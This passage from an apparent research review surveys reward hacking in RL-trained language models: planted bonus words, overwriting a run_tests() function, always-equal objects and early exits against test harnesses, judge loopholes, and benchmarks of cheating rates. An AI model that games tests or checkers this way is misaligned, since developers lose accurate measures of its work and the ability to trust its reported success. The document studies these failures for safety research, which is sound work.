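|---|---|---|
| All rules must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

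The exploit spread fastest where the task was out of reach and slowest where the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients, the directions in which each reward pushes the weights. As long as responses differ in how well they follow the rules, those differences determine most of the advantages. When every response gets the same score on the visible task, whether 0 or 1, only the word separates them.

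Suppose one of the eight rollouts in a group contains the word and earns a hidden bonus of 0.1. If the visible rewards are all equal, that rollout stands 3.0 units above the others after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.001 or 0.5 would produce the same gap. If the visible rewards instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the word, the 0.1 bonus is worth only about 0.55 units. Without the division, it would be worth 0.1 in both cases. The competition therefore depends on rescaled updates, as the effect of saturation does.

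By this account, impossible and saturated tasks should behave alike, because in both only the word determines the advantages. The observed figures were 38, 47 and 51 steps, a spread of 13 among conditions that should match. That is larger than the 7-step gap between the slower saturated task and the faster improvable one. Noise of that size wouldn't be surprising. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs of the same recipe, they were off by 23.5% on average, or about 12 steps for an onset near 50. Their model and exploit were different, but a single run is noisier than a median of five. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is probably real, but the evidence that saturated tasks are riskier than improvable ones is weaker.

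The claim about hard tasks has better evidence. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. They ran each condition ten times for 400 steps. On a hard set of problems, where the untrained model solved 20%, all ten runs ended with exploits outnumbering correct solutions. On an easier set of the same size, where it solved 49%, six runs did, and the exploit began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made only minor differences, so the easier problems appear to have done more than delay the exploit. But the untrained model failed about half of even the easier problems, so the result doesn't apply to saturated tasks. Deng and colleagues also found that the order in which a model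 meets easy and hard tasks can shift when exploits begin.

### A rule that sped the exploit up

Prime Intellect also tried a rule that conflicted with the exploit, telling the model that no word in the response could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The model used the exploit more with the rule than without it. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule limited how high the visible reward could rise, and once that reward stopped rising, the hidden one dominated training. The company warns that a check that is incompatible with a known exploit can encourage the exploit by making the honest task harder.

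The size of the penalty matters. If the new rule was the tenth in an average of ten, breaking it lowered the reward by (1 − w)/10, and the bonus was larger than that at any weight above about 9%. A response that already contained "have" or "very" had broken the rule, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty. A verifier that gave zero to every response containing the exploit would leave it no advantage. The warning therefore applies to fixes that make the honest task harder but still let the exploit raise the reward.

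Instructions in the prompt also backfired. With no added instruction, "silver" took off at step 64. It took off at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when the prompt gave permission to optimise for any scoring pattern. In a three-billion-parameter version of the model, it took off at step 53 with the prohibition and step 66 without it, but did not take off within 100 steps with permission. The company suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that the model handled "do not" less reliably than the topic itself. Permission had opposite effects on the two models, which is a reason to give neither result much weight.

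### Three phases of take-off

To see how the takeover happened, Prime Intellect tracked the share of responses containing "silver" and the variance of each reward within groups, and it describes three phases. In the baseline phase, the word is almost absent and the hidden reward hardly varies, so training has nothing to act on. During the fast ramp, the word goes from near zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps, and the hidden reward's variance climbs steeply. After lift-off, when the word stays above one half, the variance collapses because nearly every response contains the word.

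Constant growth with k = 0.23 would take the rate from 1% to 50% in 20 steps. This is a loose check, because the growth constant came from a different prompt and different words, but it suggests that rare words follow the formula reasonably well once they appear in most batches.

In every run where the exploit took over, the variance peaked within two steps of lift-off, when the word was in 34% to 58% of responses. The company calls this the moment of maximum gradient signal. The timing is almost entirely a result of arithmetic. When a share p of responses earns a 0-or-1 reward, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at one half and is already at 90% of its maximum when the share is 34%. A peak in variance can confirm that an exploit is taking over, but by then about half the rollouts already use it. At a rate of 1%, some 20 steps earlier, the variance is only 4% of its maximum.

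### From a planted word to exploits that models find

The experiment isolates amplification well. It shows that training can find and spread a habit that is unrelated to the task, that no prompt mentions and that the model initially showed in fewer than one in 600 responses, all in a run costing less than a dollar. The step counts don't carry over to other runs, because k depends on the learning rate, the bonus weight, the optimiser and the number of rollouts.

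The planted word also differs from most verifier exploits, which lose their advantage as the model learns the honest task. "Silver" adds to the visible reward, so even a response that follows every rule scores higher with the word than without it. A saturated task therefore did not protect against the exploit in the experiment, whereas a coding model that already solves its tasks would gain nothing by rewriting the tests.

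A bias in a judge model is a much closer match, and OpenAI has described one from its own production models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins to the reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it also scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Although the reward applied only to that personality, as mentions of the creatures became more common under it during training, they increased in almost the same proportion without it.

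OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It found the cause only months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. A single planted word gives a fair picture of how such a habit starts, but in production the habit also grew because the company reused model outputs as training examples, which carried it from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI's account doesn't give the step at which the habit took off, so we can't tell from it whether a longer run made the difference.

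The exploits also required no new skill, because Llama could write "silver" and even "Tuesday" before training began. Every exploit in the experiment therefore had a base rate above zero, and the runs did not test exploits that become possible only after the model learns a skill.

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the experiment. Prime Intellect released the training environment and offered free computing to anyone who wanted to extend it. It reported that one early tester used the same design to make a model talk about goblins in unrelated contexts, which shows that the set-up works for another target but doesn't check the base-rate figures or the difficulty sweep. Results have been less clear for exploits that nobody planted as a bonus. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to bring out reward hacking through RL on coding tasks, mainly with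 Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt encouraged them to. The exploits may have been too rare for runs of that length to discover, or too poorly rewarded to grow once found, and a flat hack rate is consistent with either explanation.

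## Planted exploits in coding tasks and judge-scored writing

Other researchers have had more success than EleutherAI at getting small models to cheat. They planted loopholes in coding tasks, or in the judge models that score written answers, and the models began exploiting them after anywhere from fewer than 100 to more than 450 steps. The models could also earn reward by doing the real task. The researchers measured cheating separately from the training reward, so they could tell when it began.

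### Cheating learned before the run

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic puzzle into a small software project. The model must combine given numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another holds the test. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, swap the target for an easier one, or rewrite the test to always pass. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A rollout that earns only the proxy reward counts as cheating.

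Eight off-the-shelf models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO for five epochs on up to 4,000 puzzles. At 32 puzzles per step, that is roughly 470 to 625 steps. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. In both models the cheating began as the true reward levelled off, so a pilot run that stopped while honest performance was still rising would probably have missed it.

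The six honest models behaved differently when they were first trained on worked solutions, a common way of preparing a model for RL. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had sometimes cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples (fewer than 200) were cheats. Models trained on these examples still almost never cheated when RL began, but most learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, honest when trained by RL alone, now cheated in 96% of its final answers. When the cheating examples were removed beforehand, its hack rate stayed near zero for the whole run.

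Testing the starting model would therefore have missed the problem, but a 100-step pilot would have shown it beginning. The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, never did.

Llama 3.1 8B never took up cheating, even after the contaminated examples, and the hack rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that earlier training differed between the model families, but they did not test this. Resistance also depended on the share of examples that were cheats. With 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, Llama 3.2 3B reached a hack rate of about 80% in every case, most slowly at 5%. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original set, so the share seems to matter more than the count. The result for Llama 3.1 8B shows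 only that 1.2% cheats and about 600 steps were not enough to make it cheat.

### Why some judge exploits came early and others late

The true reward for a written answer can't be checked exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used two judges in an environment called CHERRL. One judge marks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and its mark is the clean reward. The other adds 0.5 to the score if the answer contains a single planted feature. The feature was either a set of favoured words, a friendly closing phrase, a fixed layout, or a passage in which the answer praised itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on both instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench).

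Onset was the first step at which both the gap between the proxy and the clean reward and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature passed their thresholds, after smoothing over five steps. The chosen onset was the step that came up most often across 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. Because each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that one answer in five earned it. This definition dates an exploit earlier in its growth than a threshold of one half would.

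| Task | Planted feature | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
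| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| Following instructions | Friendly closing | Did not appear | |
| Medical questions | Fixed layout | Did not appear | |

A 200-step pilot would have caught three of the six exploits, and a 400-step pilot would have caught four. Both pilots would have missed self-praise, which did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3, and the untrained model scored 31.7. Their medical scores, in the same order, were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

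Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how closely each feature was associated with doing the task well. For the first 60 steps, they calculated the odds that an answer contained the feature, separately for answers with a clean score above 0.5 and for the rest. The table gives the ratio of the two odds. A friendly closing was about equally common in good and bad medical answers. Self-praise was more common in the bad ones, so training that favoured good answers would at first have discouraged it, and the bonus had to overcome that.

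Within each kind of task, the exploits appeared in the order that the odds ratios predict, which would happen by chance about one time in 36. Further runs weaken this evidence. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings, favoured words in medical answers and fixed layout in instruction following, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the relationship held, but in both comparisons the exploit with the lower odds ratio appeared first, the opposite of the prediction. The two settings involve different tasks, which may explain the reversal, but six onsets are too few to settle the question.

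A larger bonus made some exploits appear sooner. With a bonus of 1.0 instead of 0.3, favoured words reached 20% in medical answers at step 80 rather than step 139. The fixed layout reached 20% at step 169 rather than step 171, and took about 140 more steps to reach 30% regardless of the bonus. The model had trouble producing this layout even when asked for it directly, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

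Wang and colleagues say two of the exploits never appeared because those features were rare in their settings. They expect that much longer training would produce both exploits, but they didn't extend the runs to test this.

### Flaws that judges already have

CHERRL's bonuses were deliberate, but judge models also have flaws of their own. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often seven judges accepted 14 such patterns, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against the judges for 300 steps of 256 rollouts each.

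Unaided, the model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, and three runs from that starting point showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of training before RL, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They counted an exploit as established when its share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks, ten steps apart.

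Before each run, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per step, by multiplying how often the model produced the pattern by how often the judge accepted it, and then by 256. An exploit became established in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first to do so had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also did not reliably predict exploitation. Of two related judges, the one that scored 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one that scored 93.3% was exploited in only one.

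Halving the exposure roughly doubled the delay before a pattern became established. This is closer to plain policy gradient, in which the delay grows in proportion to an exploit's rarity, than to the logarithmic rule. The patterns that became established had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so. In the 36 main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established, but this probably reflects the length of the runs rather than a safe threshold. At 1.92 rewards a step, a pattern collects 576 rewards in 300 steps, about what the established patterns had needed.

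The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for the model without the added examples. Its exposure would be below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every pattern. If an exploit still needed 234 to 804 rewards, and collected them at 1.2 to 2.6 times its initial exposure as the winning exploits did, it would become established after between 3,000 and 22,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. But Microsoft AI's runs of many thousands of steps would fall in that range, and a clean 300-step run can't show whether an exploit would appear at step 10,000 or never.

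Exploits became established only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become established within 300 steps. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in coding.

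In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted one pattern that the model produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The more common pattern took hold first in all four, but in three the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, even though that pattern's starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. An exposure below 1.92 therefore doesn't prevent an exploit from taking hold after another one has. A developer who stopped a run at the first sign of trouble might have found only one of the judge's two weak points.

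### The same recipe with different outcomes

Wong, Engels and Nanda built an environment containing a mistake that a programmer could easily make. Its training set has 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that a model can replace this function by writing its own with the same name. The model's version can skip the tests or check only answers that are sure to be right.

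Before training, Qwen3-4B did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps from the start of the run, but cheating rollouts took 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct ones. After 200 steps, the model cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

A 50-step pilot would have ended before the onset. But if the exploit grew at a steady rate, about four to eight of the 256 rollouts in a step halfway to onset would have contained it, and a search for the function name would have found them.

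Every run of this basic recipe cheated. With less pressure towards the exploit, runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) could end very differently. On the easier set of problems, six of Wong and colleagues' ten runs ended up cheating. At that rate, a developer who tried the recipe once would have about a 40% chance of a clean result, and one who tried it three times would have about a 6% chance of three clean results. Even when a monitor that was right 90% of the time flagged cheating rollouts for a penalty, one run in three still cheated. When a judge model removed suspicious rollouts from training instead, two in three did. Runs mostly ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%.

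Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on similar problems to build a simulator. Repeated runs varied so much that they forecast a range of onset steps for each recipe instead of a single step. Chance matters less when an exploit is already common. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, copied hints made up 56% of accepted answers from the start, and the exploit took over with all five seeds.

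### Why EleutherAI's models did not cheat

Qwen 3 models can learn exploits. The 4-billion-parameter version learned them in CHERRL and in the test-overwriting environment, and the 8-billion version did so in Countdown-Code after seeing a few cheating examples. EleutherAI's failure with the 8- and 14-billion versions therefore needs an explanation.

EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. The exploits ranged from trivial ones, such as inserting a particular comment, to ones that were hard even for the best open coding models. The problem descriptions contained clues disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, and measured cheating by the gap between the rewards given by the faulty verifier and a sound one. In the run it describes,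 the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were real attempts at a solution with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests missed.

EleutherAI suspects that the model family explains the slow learning under RL. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. Qwen seems to have learned how to exploit the problems without acquiring a general habit of doing so. This fits its slow learning under RL, although fine-tuning on examples is a different process and the models differed in size.

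The design of the environment probably also contributed. In the test-overwriting environment, one trick works on every problem, so each reinforced example makes cheating more likely on all of them. If EleutherAI spread its exploits evenly, each would work on about 29 of the 750 problems, or 4%. A model that didn't generalize from one exploit to another would then gain little from learning any one of them. Both explanations could be true, and EleutherAI did not vary the number of exploits to separate them.

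The result is also compatible with a late onset. EleutherAI says it couldn't produce high rates of exploitation in any run it could feasibly study, so its budget limited what it could observe, and the gap was still rising slowly. Models that already know about the exploits might start using them sooner. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom got consistent cheating on contest programming problems from GPT-OSS and Olmo, another open model family, after either telling the models about the loopholes or training them on documents describing them.

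### Loopholes known in advance

Researchers who plant a loophole know what to look for, and their measurements depend on that knowledge. Wong and colleagues could look for a replaced test function, and Wang and colleagues could use a judge to detect one feature. If CHERRL's model had exploited a different weakness shared by both judges, the proxy and clean rewards would have risen together without changing the gap between them. Countdown-Code is less vulnerable to this problem because its exact check of the original puzzle exposes any false pass. Developers with large coding environments rarely have such a check.

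Researchers disagree about how realistic the loopholes are. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of cheating that declines and then returns, also lets a model edit its own evaluator, but does not claim that production systems usually work this way. It notes that restricting access to the tests would generally be simpler than the remedy it studies. Khalifa and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that other researchers have documented the same kind of access in production RL. Even so, developers can usually close a loophole they know about, so those that remain in a long run are more likely to be ones nobody noticed.

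Published onset steps are also skewed towards early ones because of how researchers choose their environments. Wong and colleagues found that their problems had to be hard enough to bring out cheating within a reasonable number of steps. Lyu and colleagues raised the base rates because the natural ones were too low for 300-step runs. Researchers with limited computing have good reason to drop or redesign an environment that shows no exploit after 500 steps, as EleutherAI did when it moved to a different model. They would see an exploit that needed 10,000 steps as a failed experiment. Much of the evidence also comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses it again, pairing test overwriting with medical conversations that partly reward flattery.

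## Exploits that need skills the model learns during training

An exploit is skill-gated if the model can't carry it out until training has taught it a necessary skill, such as reading a test harness (the code that runs the tests and reports the results), predicting what a checker will accept, or following a plan over many tool calls. The Cursor model that decompiled Java bytecode to recover a deleted interface, for example, had to recognise the file, choose a tool, run it correctly and interpret the output. By contrast, most of the loopholes that researchers planted took little skill to use; Qwen3-4B, for instance, could already write its own run_tests() function before RL began.

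Collecting more rollouts can reveal a rare exploit, but not a skill-gated one, because its base rate is zero until the model learns the skill. Only more training can change that. Training on honest tasks may be enough, because fixing a bug and fooling a test suite can both involve reading the tests. The model can therefore become able to use an exploit that has never earned a reward. The waiting and growth described earlier start only once the model has the skill. Suppose the exploit has a rate of one in 10,000 at that point and its odds grow by 1% per step. It then needs about 920 more steps to reach half of all rollouts. If the model learns the skill at step 1,500, onset comes at about step 2,420, and a 1,000-step pilot would contain no examples of the exploit even with a million rollouts per step.

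Treating an exploit's base rate as exactly zero is a simplification, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Skills also improve gradually. Suppose an exploit takes ten correct tool calls. If the model gets each call right 20% of the time, about one attempt in 10 million succeeds. At 50%, one in 1,024 succeeds, and at 80%, about one in nine. Ordinary practice with tools could produce this entire increase.

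In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a model that tried early on to tamper with its evaluator, failed and gave up, but later succeeded. In such a case, the failed attempts would be visible long before one worked, if someone looked for attempts as well as false passes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

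An exploit that appears late doesn't necessarily depend on a skill learned during training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles about trains. The model had to state a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains also passed. For about 250 steps, the proxy reward from this verifier matched a stricter score that rejected such lists. Then the stricter score levelled off while the proxy reward kept climbing, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. Copying out a list of names takes almost no skill, so the exploit more likely appeared late because the list became attractive only when the model stopped getting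 better at finding rules.

Asking the starting model to perform an exploit makes it easier to tell whether the exploit needs a skill learned during training or was only rare at first. Qwen3-4B could usually produce CHERRL's fixed layout when asked directly, so that exploit was rare but possible from the start.

### An early report of sudden shifts

The idea that added capability can lead to cheating is older than RL on reasoning models. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied RL agents in simulated environments with deliberately flawed proxy rewards, varying the size of the agent's model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability switched to a different behaviour, and the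 true reward dropped sharply.

In one environment, an agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depended on their journey times. Smaller models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic kept moving quickly while the agent's car was stuck.

Pan and colleagues warned that such shifts make monitoring difficult, because tests on a weaker agent may give no sign of what a stronger one will do. However, training time was only one of four things they varied, and their agents were not language models. They also measured the outcome but not the skills that led to it.

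### Three skills that came before cheating

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured the skills directly. They trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 contest programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete harness. A complete harness supplied the true reward, which they used only for measurement. The model could fool the incomplete harness by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, exiting the program early, or planting a configuration file that the testing software loads. A rollout counted as cheating if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

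Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME, from the initials of their paper's title, for a combination of three skills: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether a weak checker would accept it, and explaining how a solution could pass the checker without solving the task. They measured these skills in three ways. Judge models looked for evidence of each skill in the reasoning the model wrote during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model direct questions about a fixed set of tasks and solutions, and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5. They also looked for directions in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponded to high scores. Human annotators agreed with the judges on 92% of the labels they checked.

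| Skill | Question put to the model | Onset in direct answers | Onset in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Does this solution solve the task? | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | How could it pass while failing the task? | Step 103 | Step 96 |

Sustained cheating, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. The true reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 while the proxy reward climbed to 0.86. A 100-step pilot would have ended near the peak in true reward, before sustained cheating began.

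The model's written reasoning gave less warning of exploits than its answers to direct questions did. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the model revealed when asked was missing from its written reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues combined the three skills into a single score, the share of a fixed set of cheating solutions for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on every skill. This share passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating. This gap depends partly on the choice of 0.35, although they report that the share also passed nearby thresholds before sustained cheating.

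The order of events fits skill-gating but doesn't establish it. The combined score was already about 0.15 when the model was still honest, so none of the skills was wholly absent. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model used the exploit before it could explain it. At step 40 it used the always-equal object and believed this was a correct solution, and it wrote only at step 140 that the trick would pass without solving the problem. The direct questions are also easier than finding an exploit, because they give the model a finished solution, mention a limited evaluator and ask for the mechanism. They test whether the model can explain a trick, which is a different skill from inventing one.

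There is better evidence that the skills contribute to cheating once it is under way. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three activation directions, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on a separate test fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Ordinary failures increased, so removing the directions did not turn cheats into correct solutions.

The result closest to a skill threshold comes from comparing models of different sizes. With the same training budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for the 7-billion version and 0.78 and 65% for the 14-billion version. A developer who piloted this recipe on the smallest model to save money would have seen very little cheating. Every run had the same length, so we can't tell whether the small model would have caught up with more steps.

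### Forecasting from the skills

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the combined score could predict the hack rate 20 steps later. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by current hack rate and current score.

| Current hack rate | Later hack rate, low score | Later hack rate, middle score | Later hack rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
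| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly cheated but had a high score later cheated more than low-scoring checkpoints that already cheated 15–30% of the time. Sustained cheating began within about 20 steps after a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps after 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15.

This comparison may understate the value of the hack rate. The lowest group includes both a checkpoint that cheats in one rollout in 10,000 and one that cheats in one in 25, which would be far apart in time if the rate grew steadily. Part of the score's added value could come from separating them. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent observations.

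It is also unclear whether the 40-step lead would grow in a longer run. If it stays at about a quarter of the time to onset, developers would have nearly 1,000 steps of warning before a model starts cheating at step 4,000. If it stays at 40 steps, a developer who tests a checkpoint every 100 steps could miss the warning.

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it was cheating in 40% of rollouts, and continued training each copy under a different reward. When they closed two of the three tricks, the model switched to the remaining one, and its ability to explain that trick rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the trick did. When they trained on the true reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed at around 0.73. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared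 with 164 the first time. In a run with several stages, a later stage can therefore start with the skill already in place, so a pilot of that stage would have to start from the same trained model, not the original one.

These results all come from coding problems scored by one kind of test software, with three exploits that the researchers knew in advance. The direct questions work because someone can collect examples of the cheating and show them to the model. There would be no such examples for an exploit that nobody has thought of.

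### Models before and after reasoning training

If RL teaches the skills that cheating needs, finished models with more RL should cheat more when they get the chance. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of a model and a version of it with reasoning RL. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of Olmo 3 32B. The paper tested them in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarise an empty file, and a loose checker would accept an invented summary. In another, the model could reach its quota by logging an invalid sale.

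The version with more RL cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Olmo had the smallest increase, and its earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two RL-trained models. Across the pairs, the cheating rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Some of this seems to depend on skill. The models without reasoning RL had trouble getting through the more complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, so they could not cheat there. But each pair of models shows only the cheating rate before and after reasoning RL, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether the rate climbs smoothly during training or jumps.

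*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. The designers had left shortcuts in place, such as copying answers from the grader's files. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both models started from the same pretrained base model, and R1-Zero's training applied RL directly to it.

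| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Cheating became more common in longer jobs, with a sharp rise when Thaman linked five tasks in a chain. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step in each family is the first one graded on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. This is simpler than supposing that cheating depends on the ability to plan over many steps. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, which is too few to measure how any one model's cheating rate changes with chain length.

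The low rates also call for some caution. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family, with six steps per instance. One exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, but the reported rates for V3 in the four families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is far too large for this mismatch to explain, but the second digit of the smaller figures means little.

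The closest thing to a test of run length is a pair of models in Helff and colleagues' work. Olmo 3 32B gave no list-style answers in 1,000 train puzzles, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which they describe as having the same set-up with extended RL, gave 13. If both models were equally likely to cheat, all 13 would come from the same model only about once in 4,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The extra RL doesn't seem to have made the model better at the puzzles, though. It solved 81% of the easiest group, compared with 99% for its predecessor, and it solved no more of the hardest group than its predecessor did.

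### Longer reasoning at test time

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also report that a larger "RL reasoning budget" has a weakly positive effect on cheating. They varied how much finished models reasoned before answering, not how long the models were trained. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting was 2,480 tokens and the high setting was 16,000. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the companies' own "low" and "high" settings.

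All six models cheated more at the high reasoning setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task setup in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at either other setting. Helff and colleagues found a stronger effect on the train puzzles, where GPT-5 mini gave no list-style answers at low effort, 32 in 1,000 at medium effort and more than 80 in 1,000 at high effort.

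Neither result measures the effect of a longer training run, but they could still matter for one because rollouts often lengthen as RL proceeds. A model that reasons for ten times as long late in a run has more chances to notice a loophole, even if its skills haven't changed. Separating the effect of longer reasoning from that of new skills would require testing early and late checkpoints with the same limit on reasoning.

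### What else differs between the models

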